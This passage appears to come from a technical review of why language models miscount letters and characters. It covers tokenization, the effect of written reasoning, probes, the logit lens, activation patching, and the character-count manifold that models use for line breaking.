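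Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, got a different result from single-letter tokens, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's letter-counting score from 66.5% to 73.5%. But the same tokens lowered its score on CUTE, the set of spelling and editing tasks used to test byte models, from 68.0% to 52.7%. Models almost never receive ordinary words split into single letters, and Zheng and colleagues found evidence that models treat such words as misspellings. The harm from unfamiliar input may cancel out the benefit of seeing the letters, and this possibility also weakens Xu and Ma's case against tokenization.

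### What the evidence on tokenization measures

Part of the disagreement is about what "tokenization" refers to. CharBench compares words that the tokenizer cuts in different ways, but the models receive all of them as tokens. The comparison can show that how a word is cut matters little for counting a letter, but not how the models would do without tokens. If a model has to recall the spelling of every token from training, one long token may be no harder to spell than three short ones.

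Splitting the input instead tests whether a model trained on tokens can use individual letters without further training. Converting a model to bytes is a fairer test because the model gets further training on the new input. As the previous section showed, the converted models improved but still made many errors.

Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) argue in *SyntaxBench* that tokenization affects how well models count characters. They asked open models for the number of characters in English words and in random strings of the same lengths. Without reasoning or worked examples, the models were right on 97.7% of English words that are a single token, but on only 46.2% of those with six or more tokens. This difference is weak evidence on its own, because words with more tokens are usually longer. The random strings are better evidence. Tokenizers split them into shorter pieces, with 1.9 characters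 per token against 3.2 for English, and the models counted them more accurately than English words of the same length, even though familiarity would be expected to favour the English words.

The effect is not general, though. Larni and colleagues compared English with random text 197 times, across models, tasks and numbers of worked examples, and found a significant difference in only 25 cases. Random text was easier in 23 of them.

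These findings are compatible if counting letters involves two separate difficulties, retrieving the letters from the tokens and adding them up within a single forward pass. Single-letter tokens make the retrieval unnecessary, but the model still has to add up the letters.

### Reasoning and code

Written reasoning helps with both. When Xu and Ma asked Llama 3 how many a's are in "confusable", it answered two. When told to reason first, it wrote out c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e and found one. They tried several ways of getting models to reason, and all greatly improved the scores. The most reliable was to sample several chains of thought and take the most common answer. With reasoning, GPT-4o scored close to 100% on all four of their tasks: counting a letter, counting different letters, giving the length of a word, and checking whether a word contains a given string.

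The tokens in the question were the same as before, so GPT-4o must have been able to spell nearly all the words it had miscounted. Its errors on this test were therefore mostly failures to use information it had. That is less clear for smaller models, which spell less reliably.

Training on the task itself had limited success. Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on 10,000 letter-counting examples, which raised its accuracy from 34.6% to 70.4%, but always answering "1" would have scored higher. The training also reduced its accuracy at counting distinct letters from 57.8% to 35.0%. Models with extra training in mathematics did not do noticeably better than general ones.

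Models trained on program code also failed when they answered in ordinary language. When Xu and Ma asked the same models to write Python programs, the programs solved the tasks. Counting a letter takes one line of Python, and writing that line requires neither the word's spelling nor the count.

### Maps, boards and tables

Few people need a chatbot to count the r's in a word, but many tasks depend on the position of characters. *SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) collects ten such tasks. One uses text maps of the puzzle game Sokoban, where each character in the map stands for a wall, a box or the player. The tokenizer may merge several squares into one token, which makes it harder for the model to tell which column an object is in.

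In the table, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 are ordinary models, and the others are trained to reason before they answer. OpenAI's o4-mini appears twice, at low and high reasoning settings.

| Correct (%) | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a Sokoban map | 48 | 79 | 98 | 99 | 74 | 89 |
| Rebuild a text from a log of keystrokes | 0 | 0 | 100 | 94 | 95 | 98 |
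| Mask part of phone, card and ID numbers | 59 | 54 | 98 | 96 | 86 | 88 |
| Find five in a row on a board, across or down | 36 | 53 | 97 | 93 | 77 | 97 |
| Find five in a row on a board, diagonally | 34 | 30 | 94 | 81 | 42 | 97 |
| Draw a table with aligned columns | 21 | 41 | 36 | 24 | 34 | 59 |

GPT-5 is better than GPT-4 in many ways besides reasoning, so the two columns for o4-mini show the effect of reasoning more clearly. More reasoning raised o4-mini's score on every task in the table and more than doubled it on diagonal lines. It also made the answers much longer. On the board game, o4-mini used about 2,100 tokens per answer at the low setting and 13,000 at the high one. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 used over 12,000 tokens going back and forth over a single row of the board.

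Aligned tables are the exception. DeepSeek-R1 used 36 times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 but aligned fewer tables correctly. To align a table, the model has to control the width of its text as it writes, and working out the right number of spaces beforehand does not guarantee that it will produce them.

Hou and colleagues blame tokenization for many of the failures, and they kept the tasks simple to rule out faulty logic. But they did not test this explanation by giving the models the same maps and boards split into single characters. DeepSeek-V3 found 53% of the straight lines and 30% of the diagonal ones, although the same tokenizer split both kinds of board. Some of the difficulty must therefore come from following a diagonal through text that the model receives as one long row.

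Small models often gained nothing from reasoning. A version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's output read 11% of the Sokoban maps correctly, compared with 29% for the ordinary version. Hou and colleagues also controlled how long the small reasoning model worked on DNA, RNA and protein sequences, cutting it off or inserting "Wait" to keep it going. Its answers improved as its reasoning grew to about 2,000 tokens, then got worse.

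They also trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B to read how often each character occurs in a string. The probes did better on ordinary words than on random letters. This is hard to reconcile with SyntaxBench, where random strings were often easier, although the two studies used different tasks and models.

### How the models of 2026 do

CharBench covers no model newer than DeepSeek-V3, partly because Uzan and Pinter needed access to the tokenizers, and SyntaxBench covers only open models of up to 32 billion parameters. How well the strongest closed models perform therefore has to be inferred from related tasks.

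*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tests GPT-5.2 on three problems, including deciding which of two symbols is in the majority. With reasoning switched off, the model's accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, even at the low setting, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in line with the size of the problem. So even a strong model of the GPT-5 generation could reliably compare two counts only with reasoning on. ChatGPT's voice mode was still miscounting letters when Landymore wrote about it in September 2026.

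It is getting harder to test how well models answer without reasoning, because some models reason even when the user asks only for the answer. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), a study of counting dots in images, found that Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens for such answers at its low setting. A high score on an answer-only test may therefore come from reasoning the user never sees.

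For open models, Larni and colleagues switched reasoning on and off directly. The table gives scores after four worked examples. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, ran only with reasoning.

| Correct (%) | Qwen3.6-27B, at once | Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning | Gemma4-31B, at once | Gemma4-31B, reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the length of a string | 98.0 | 100.0 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 97.2 |
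| Say whether a letter occurs | 98.1 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| Recognise a palindrome | 95.2 | 88.6 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 99.4 |
| Count the edits that turn one string into another | 32.8 | 29.8 | 37.5 | 39.5 | 89.0 |
| Extract the text between two character positions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.8 |

Models small enough to run on one or two graphics cards now answer simple questions about single words almost perfectly, even without reasoning first. Reasoning adds little on these questions and can lower accuracy. Qwen3.6-27B missed 23% of the real palindromes with reasoning on, compared with 9% without it. Gemma's scores are the same in both modes on most tasks, but this could be because it barely reasoned in either.

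*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that reasoning has equally uneven effects on how far models can count. Reasoning raised the limit by 64% in one model and 113% in another, and made no difference in two more. It lowered the limit by 40% in a model that kept recounting in groups until it ran out of tokens.

The last row of the table is the hardest position task. The model gets a document of 200 to 500 words and two character positions, and has to return the text between them, which a program could do with one short expression. The English documents average 2,128 characters, so a model that wrote out and numbered every character could easily exceed the limit of 8,192 tokens that Larni and colleagues set. Some of these failures may reflect that limit, but the models also didn't find a shorter method.

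Leaving the work to a program can still fail if the model must first copy the text into the code. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy long strings of two symbols and to turn lists of measurements into Python lists. All three made errors on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50%. They did worst on repetitive text. Wen and colleagues trace this to the way models represent position. A model seems to look for an earlier passage that resembles what it has just written and continue from there, rather than keep track of its place in the original, so it makes mistakes when several passages look alike. A program that reads the original file directly avoids the problem.

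## The right count inside the model, the wrong count in the answer

When GPT-4o miscounts a letter and then gets the count right by writing the word out, it must have had the spelling stored all along, but it may not have computed the correct count the first time. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, arguing that smaller models frequently compute the correct count internally and that the last layers then suppress it in favour of a wrong one. If so, better access to the letters would not help much, because the model loses the correct count after computing it.

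The claim depends on the difference between encoding a count and using it. A hidden state encodes the count if some formula can recover the count from it. The model uses the count if a different count in the hidden state would have led to a different answer. Datta and colleagues have fairly good evidence that the models encode something about letter counts, but much weaker evidence that they use it.

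### Models that always answer "1"

Datta and colleagues gave the models sentences to complete, such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and took the most probable next token as the answer. Each answer came from a single forward pass, so the models could not reason in writing first. The 10,000 prompts used several wordings, and the correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. The twelve models came from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 families and had between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half had been trained further to follow instructions.

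The base models scored close to 33%, the chance level for three equally common answers, and most of them were not really counting. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to almost everything, while the Llama models spread their answers about evenly, whatever the word. Either pattern would score about a third on a balanced set. The instruction-tuned models mostly switched between "1" and "2" and scored around 40%. Datta and colleagues attribute the slightly better score of one of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to its habit of answering "1", the most common count in natural words. That can't explain a better score on a balanced set, where "1" is no more common than "3".

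These habits also explain why Qwen and Gemma did worse on vowels than on consonants, and why models generally did worse on words with more tokens. Vowels repeat more often than consonants, and longer words contain more repeats, so a model that always answers "1" will be wrong more often in both cases. On everyday words, that answer is often right, as it would have been in Xu and Ma's tests.

### What the probes read

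Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter and each layer to test whether the models still encoded the correct count. For each letter, they took 1,000 words without it from the online dictionary Wiktionary, 1,000 with one occurrence, 1,000 with two, and so on for as long as there were enough words. The probes were right more than 80% of the time at the word's last token in most layers of every model.

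Datta and colleagues compared probes at several positions in Qwen2.5-3B. Probes for the letters within a single token were the most accurate, at over 90% in the first layers. Accuracy was still above 80% at the last token of the word, but below 80% in every layer at the last token of the prompt. The model produces its answer from that last position, so some of the information gets lost on the way there. They call the loss moderate, and it is too small to explain answers at chance level.

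However, the 80% is not directly comparable with the models' 33%. The probes had an extra class, words without the letter, and telling "none" from "some" is probably the easiest part of the task. With four equally common classes, a probe that always recognized words without the letter could reach 80% overall with only 73% accuracy on words containing it one, two or three times. For a rare letter such as q, there may be hardly any words with two or three to distinguish from words with one.

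A bigger problem is that each letter has its own probe. The researchers set the letter when they choose a probe, but the model has to identify it from the question and then pick the right count. If the hidden state contained only a rough record of the word's spelling, 26 probes could each extract a count from it even though the model had not counted anything. One check would be to apply the r probe to prompts that ask about a different letter. If it predicted the number of r's just as well, it would be reading the spelling and not an answer. Datta and colleagues report no such test. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues made a similar comparison for word length, and there the probes succeeded only when the prompt asked for the length.

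The probes also found the right count when the model's answer was wrong, and Datta and colleagues treat this as central evidence that the model has the count but fails to use it. This adds little evidence for Qwen2.5-3B, because that model answers "1" to nearly everything. The words it gets wrong are those with two or three of the letter, so any probe that recognises such words will be right when the model is wrong.

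### The missing control task

Datta and colleagues did not run a control task, in which a second probe is trained on randomly assigned labels. They argue that it would be pointless here because no word appears in both the training and the test set, so memorising words would not help. Hewitt and Liang (2019), who devised the check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, support this argument. A probe can get random labels right only for words it has already seen, so it would score at chance on new words however much it could memorise.

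But words in the test set often consist of tokens that also appear in the training set. Suppose "strawberry" is in the training set and "blueberry" in the test set, and both end in the token "berry". The probe can then learn that this token goes with two r's, even if the model has encoded nothing about its spelling. Linear probes are good at adding up such counts over the tokens of a word.

A more useful control would be a model with random weights, which receives the same tokens but has learned nothing about them. When Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe to identify parts of speech, it scored 96.6% on the second layer of a trained network and 96.3% on a version whose upper layers were untrained. A probe can therefore score well even when the model has learned little of what is being tested. This concern mostly doesn't apply to the probes for single tokens, because their test tokens were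 new as well, and they had the highest accuracy of all. Their results are good evidence that the hidden states carry information about the letters in each token, but the model would still have to use that information to work out the answer.

### The logit lens

To find out where the count goes missing, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020. It takes the model's final step, which turns the last hidden state into token scores, or logits, and applies it to the hidden state after an earlier layer k:

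score of token t after layer k = wₜ · norm(hₖ)

Here wₜ is the list of output weights for token t, and "norm" rescales the hidden state as the model does before its final step. The scores give the answer the model would produce if it stopped at layer k. Unlike a probe, the lens is not trained, so it finds a count only if the count is already in the form that the model's output step uses.

Datta and colleagues tracked the gap between the probability of the model's eventual answer and the probability of the right count. They say suppression occurs when this gap widens. In the last layer, the probability of the model's habitual answer rose by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 points in LLaMA3.2-3B. They then calculated how much of the suppression came from the attention and how much from the small networks in the last two layers.

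| Average suppression, percentage points | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Network in the second-to-last layer | 4 | negligible |
| Attention in the last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| Network in the last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

The Qwen figures for the last layer add up to 17 points, well short of 30, so the two measurements probably count different things.

"Suppression" is a strong word for a widening gap, because the gap can widen without the right answer becoming less probable. If the wrong answer goes from 30% to 50% while the right one stays at 20%, the gap grows from 10 to 30 points. Some widening is also guaranteed. The averages come from about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, and the model picks the most probable token, so the gap on these prompts must be positive at the end. In earlier layers it may be close to zero only because neither number has much probability yet. Venkatesh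 (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found that in a small Llama model the lens did not show a number as the top token until four fifths of the way through the layers.

The lens is less reliable in early layers. Barez and colleagues point out that intermediate hidden states may not have the format it assumes. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in two older models, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also finds the lens's top predictions for early layers hard to trust. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that information which later layers rely on may not show up as a top token. These problems matter less near the end of the network, where Datta and colleagues locate the suppression, but they make it harder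 to establish that the right count was ahead in earlier layers.

A better measure would compare how often the right count leads before the last layers with how often it leads after them. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) reports such figures for Qwen3-8B, on questions about how many animals of one kind a passage mentions. At the position that produces the answer, the lens's top number was right 41.6% of the time at the best layer, about three quarters of the way through, and 38.6% of the time at the end, a drop of three points. Probes could recover the count almost perfectly from early layers on, so in this model most counts never reached the form that the output step uses, and late suppression can't explain the resulting errors.

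### Activation patching

Activation patching is an experiment on the model's computation, whereas probes and the logit lens only read it. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state or the output of one component from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes. Datta and colleagues used pairs such as "The number of a's in apple is" (the clean prompt) and "The number of a's in ada is" (the corrupted one). They measured how strongly the model favoured the clean prompt's right answer, here "1", by taking its logit and subtracting the average logit of the two leading wrong answers. They called this difference Δ and computed

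restoration = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted)

Suppose Δ is 2 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and the copy raises it from −1 to 0.5. The copy has then recovered 1.5 of the 3-point difference between the runs, so restoration is 50%. Negative restoration means the copied state made the right answer less likely.

Copying the attention output of any single layer restored little, usually less than 5%, and these effects were spread across many layers. Datta and colleagues found no attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) that specialised in carrying letter information to the end of the prompt. One head in Qwen2.5-3B had a restoration of about −10 to −15%, which they count as further evidence of late suppression. They say this head is in the final layer but label it layer 32, though the model has 36 layers, so it may not be among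 the parts identified with the logit lens.

The choice of prompts limits what these results can show. Datta and colleagues kept only pairs in which the clean run already favoured the right count over the average of its rivals, so they traced how information reaches the answer when the model does fairly well, but their claim is about what happens when it fails. They also copied states in only one direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from clean to corrupted runs shows which states are enough to restore an answer, while copying the other way shows which states the answer needs.

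### Larger models and written reasoning

Datta and colleagues saw the same patterns in their larger models and conclude that the failure is structural, meaning that scale won't fix it. But their largest model has 9 billion parameters, and GPT-4o counted most letters correctly in CharBench even without written reasoning, although low counts are probably common in that benchmark.

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, tested models of 14 to 72 billion parameters on a related task, counting the words in lists of 3 to 15 words. The models made many errors even though the task doesn't involve spelling. Within the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy rose with scale, from 57.5% at 14 billion parameters to 70.4% at 32 billion and 88.7% at 72 billion.

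They tested their probes against controls that the letter-counting study lacks. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true length 85 to 96% of the time. A probe trained on shuffled labels was right about 7% of the time, and always guessing the most common length would have been right 11 to 26% of the time. A probe trained to predict the model's own answer was right in only 40 to 76% of these cases, so the true length was easier to recover than the wrong number the model was about to produce.

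Ait Hou and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the number of cases in which the probe is right and the model is wrong. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe was right 92.7% of the time and the model was wrong 42.5% of the time. If the two were independent, both would happen in 39% of cases, and the actual figure was 38%. An accurate probe and an error-prone model would therefore produce about this many cases by chance. When the researchers trained the probe on lists of up to ten words, it also put all longer lists at about ten, which is not what one would expect if the model kept a running total.

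When Ait Hou and colleagues asked three models to list the items before giving the number, the errors nearly vanished, and all three models got at least 97% right. The same last layers that had produced the wrong numbers now produced the right ones, so they do not always block correct counts. Datta and colleagues take the need for written reasoning as a sign of a structural fault, but it could equally mean that reasoning puts the count into a form these layers can use. Their results apply to models that have to answer at once and don't establish what happens in models that reason first.

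### Removing the layers under suspicion

If a late component suppresses the right count, removing it should make the right count appear. Datta and colleagues did not try this, but Venkatesh did, on an even simpler task. The prompt repeats a word such as "apple" several times and asks how often it appears. Each "apple" is one token, so the task doesn't involve spelling. Llama-3.2-1B answers "8" for any list of 8 to 15 apples, although a probe recovers the true number almost perfectly. Venkatesh traced the "8" to the small network in layer 14 of 16 and set that network's output to zero. In the 3-billion-parameter model, where the corresponding network is in layer 26 of 28, Venkatesh also tried replacing its output with an average taken from lists of different words.

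| Apples in the list | 1B, unchanged | 1B, network removed | 3B, network removed | 3B, output replaced by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the smaller model, the removal corrected none of the errors and spoiled the one right answer. Venkatesh describes the network as overwriting a correct count, but the logit lens showed "12" just before layer 14 for every length tested. The network replaced one fixed answer with another. The larger model fits the description better, since the averaged output brought every answer to within one of the truth. Separating the words with commas or line breaks also made this model count ten apples correctly. (The probe result is weaker than it looks, because a list with more apples is also a longer prompt, and the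 probe may have read the length.)

Ait Hou and colleagues tried a milder intervention on Qwen2.5-32B, reversing and halving the output of one late network. This corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Releasing a suppressed count should not spoil that many correct answers, so the intervention looks more like it replaced one bias with another.

### Changing the count

Garcia tested letter counting in Qwen3-8B, with answers limited to the digits 1 to 9. The model was right 49.3% of the time, and a probe was right 96.8% of the time. Garcia then retrained only the output weights for the nine digits, which are 36,864 of the model's eight billion weights, and the model's accuracy rose to 98.0%. Garcia concludes from this and similar results that the model contains the count but can't output it. However, the retrained weights are in effect a new probe whose result becomes the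 model's answer. Like the first probe, they show that the count is easy to decode, but not whether the original model ever uses it.

A count is available for use if the model's later layers can turn it into an answer without retraining. One can test this by shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction for words the model miscounts. The answer should change with the encoded count, while a random shift of the same size should have little effect. The evidence would be stronger if the same shift worked for different letters and for words that share no tokens. We need evidence of this kind before it makes sense to ask whether a model that answers "two" was being dishonest.

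*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that pushing a small vision-language model's hidden states along a probe's direction improved its object counts by about 6 to 8 percentage points on two sets of test images. Larger pushes did not keep helping.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* reports the most thorough test with text, using sequences of identical items and six open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. In all six, a probe could read the count at the last token of the prompt. But changing the count there along the probe's direction left the answer the same in almost every case. Copying the entire final hidden state from another prompt did transfer that prompt's answer, so the position matters, but the part of the state that the probe reads does not determine the answer.

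They had more success when they shifted the count at all the earlier item positions at once, from the middle layers onward. The answer then moved in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item added to the count, and random shifts did much less. These three models do use a count, but at a different place from where one would naturally look for it. The other three did not respond. Even in the three that did, the same shift moved the answer by at most 0.1 per item once the sequence was longer than the model could reliably count. The encoded count therefore had almost no influence in just those cases where the model gets the answer wrong.

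## Line width: a model that tracks characters it was never shown

The evidence that a model uses a count it encodes is much better for line breaking than for the letter counts Datta and colleagues studied. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a running count of characters inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and showed that it affects what the model writes next. The model needs this count to continue text whose lines stop at about the same width, as in many emails, program files and court rulings, but it never has to write the count down.

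### The sum behind a line break

One of their prompts is an unfinished text wrapped at 50 characters. It opens with a 49-character line about gallium and continues:

```
the engineers on the project chose the chemical
element with atomic number 13, also called
```

The obvious next word is "aluminum". In a second version, the atomic number is 50, so the next word is "tin". Whether the word belongs on the same line depends on simple arithmetic.

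| | "aluminum" | "tin" |
|---|---|---|
| Characters used so far | 42 | 42 |
| Line width | 50 | 50 |
| Characters left | 8 | 8 |
| Next word, with the space before it | 9 | 4 |
| Line length with the word added | 51 | 46 |
| Correct continuation | line break | "tin" |

None of these numbers is in the model's input, so the model has to infer the width from where earlier lines stopped. These two lines aren't enough to determine it exactly. The first line has 49 characters, so the width is at least 49. Adding the next word, "the", would have made 53, so the width is at most 52. At a width of 52, "aluminum" would have stayed on the line.

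To test the ability more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

### How the count works

The model builds its count from the lengths of tokens, which their embeddings reflect. Five attention heads in the first layer do most of the adding. Each head attends only to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The heads switch at different points in the line. Their combined output is roughly the number of tokens times four, the typical length of a token, plus a correction if the tokens are longer or shorter than usual. The estimate for a line of ten tokens would start at about 40 characters, and a few long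 words would raise it.

This method approximates the true count well. Predictions from the output of the five heads account for 93% of the variation in the count (R² = 0.93). Adding heads from the second layer, for 11 in total, raises R² to 0.97, and a linear probe on the full hidden state at that point reaches 0.985. Another kind of probe, which picks one of 150 possible counts, has a root mean squared error of 5 characters. This is consistent with the linear probe's result, since an R² of 0.985 means a typical error of about five characters if the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150.

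Gurnee and colleagues found that the model stores the character count in a more complicated arrangement than the straight line that the linear probe's success might suggest. They used an automatic method to break hidden states down into features, which are directions that become active on particular kinds of text. Ten features followed the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so both were active at the end of the "aluminum" prompt. The ranges got wider as the counts got larger.

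They then averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among these averages. In that six-dimensional space, the counts lay in order along a twisting curve that looks like a coiled spring from some angles. Such a curve is called a one-dimensional manifold.

A curve that twists through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without needing very large vectors. On a straight line, 150 would have to be very far from 1 for the model to tell 41 from 42, and the rescaling of hidden states between layers would squeeze the large counts together. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions.

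The curve also lets the model compare the count with the line width. At each line break, the hidden state encodes the length of the line that has just ended, on a similar curve. An attention head gives more weight to earlier positions that match the current one, and what counts as a match depends on the head's own weights. Certain heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate one curve relative to the other before matching them. A version with a single circle shows the idea. Suppose a count of i characters is at the angle θi, the width w is at the angle θw, and the head rotates the count forward by θε. The match is then

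score = cos(θ(i + ε − w))

which is highest when w − i = ε, or when exactly ε characters are left. With ε = 5, it peaks at 45 characters if the width is 50, and at 75 if the width is 80, so the same head works for any width. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the score would be proportional to i × w, which keeps rising and has no peak near the end of the line.

In the real model, Gurnee and colleagues measured the similarity between the directions for character count and line width, on a scale where 1 means identical. It was at most about 0.25 in the ordinary hidden states and close to 1 after a boundary head had transformed them. A single head's output is ambiguous because it is much the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs separates all the values that matter.

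In the last step, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the next word. Late in the network, it represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the predicted word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text, it ranked a true break above a non-break 91% of the time. Some errors occur because the model predicts the wrong word. The model also has features that become active only when the predicted word is too long, and others only when it just fits.

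Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width. It might use the longest line or an average that favours recent ones. They also note that their first attempts, which relied on probes, mostly failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they had not expected the model to store the width only at the line breaks.

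### Changing the count

The findings so far don't show that the model uses the count it computes. To test whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues first removed the count's directions from the hidden states at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, and changed little elsewhere.

They then changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt from 42 to other values. If μ₄₂ is the average hidden state at 42 characters and μ_c the average at c characters, the new hidden state is

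h_new = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They made this change in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens. With c = 20, for instance, the model should behave as if it had 30 characters left, which is plenty for "aluminum". Changing the count did affect whether the model broke the line, and changing it only within the six dimensions was enough. A similar change to the number of characters remaining also worked.

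Knowing the mechanism also let Gurnee and colleagues predict an error. In a git diff, a standard format for listing changes to a program, @@ marks a place where a line count might sensibly restart. They noticed that heads that normally attend to the previous line break sometimes attend to @@ instead. When they inserted @@ into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, these heads divided their attention and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. They call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

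They also tried 180 pairs of characters in the same place. With the original prompt, the model gave the line break a probability of 0.79. Most pairs changed this probability moderately and left the break as the most likely continuation. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of those were code symbols, such as >> and ||. The pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more, as one would expect if these heads supply the count.

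### The same count in other models

Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the mechanism in open models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a line break where one belonged. They also trained linear probes to read the character count at each layer. Where the paper gives accuracy only for a model family, the table shows the family's range.

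| Model | Line breaks predicted (%) | Best probe R² | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7 (family) | 0.363 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1 | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8 | 0.724 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1 (family) | 0.491 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 0.852 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9 | 0.868 | 11 |

Most of these models have a readable character count, though it is clearest at a later layer than in Haiku. Model size doesn't explain the differences in how well they predict line breaks, because the largest GPT-2 model predicted only 19.7% of the breaks and the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training text matters more, but they did not test this by training models on different texts.

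The probe scores are a poor guide to how well a model breaks lines. Probes recover the character count about as well from Pythia-160m as from Pythia-410m, but the smaller model gets little more than half as many line breaks right. They recover it much less well from Gemma 3 4B, yet models in its family break lines at least as well as Pythia-410m.

Sinii and Balagansky also found the spring-like curve. In the stronger models, it makes one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the width of the test text. The shape may therefore partly reflect the range of counts the researchers averaged over, and by itself it doesn't show that the models compare widths the way Haiku does.

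*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) tested whether the count affects the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the three directions that held most of the count sharply increased the model's errors, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. The model was not very precise, though. On text with widths of up to 300 characters, it misplaced the break by an average of 13.5 characters, and by 32.9 when the text offered only one to three examples of where to break.

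They then trained the model in two ways. Ordinary training on correct line breaks reduced the average error to 4.6 characters. The second method did not use the model's output and only pushed the hidden states at layer 5 towards an ideal spiral. It reduced the error to 7.3 characters, which is good evidence that the spiral is connected to the task.

But improving the spiral is not enough to make the model place line breaks accurately. The model trained on the spiral alone matched the ideal shape much better than the one trained on line breaks (an R² of 0.93 against 0.73), yet it placed the breaks less accurately. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved spiral from either model into the original, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Both kinds of training must also have changed something outside the directions the researchers were tracking.

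A related mechanism appears in a larger model on tasks other than wrapping. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes three attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B whose output grows as a stretch of text nears its expected end. In one experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, followed by a third, which the model predicted would be the same length. The researchers then replaced the hidden states at the ends of the first two strings with states from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model now predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, although the text of the prompt had not changed.

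The heads match the current position with the expected length on two aligned curves, as in Haiku. They are also active near the ends of table cells, fixed-length file identifiers and tweets quoted in news articles. Dunefsky and colleagues found that the model stores these inferred lengths in a similar form to lengths that a user states, as in a request for a ten-word sentence. A number in the prompt can therefore enter the same system that tracks inferred lengths. Dunefsky and colleagues did not test whether the model can turn an inferred length into a number in its answer.

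### How the ability forms

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, ICML 2026) tracked the character count as a small model learned to break lines in artificial text. The curve formed during an abrupt change in training, at the same time as the model began to place breaks accurately. Removing the count's directions made no difference before that change, but did more and more damage as the curve took shape.

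This is stronger evidence than finding a curve in a finished model, because the curve, its effect and the ability all appear together. But the task was simpler than Haiku's. All the text had the same width, so the model could learn that width once instead of inferring it from earlier lines. The results show how a character count can form, but not how a model learns to compare that count with a width that changes between documents.

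### Close enough for a line break

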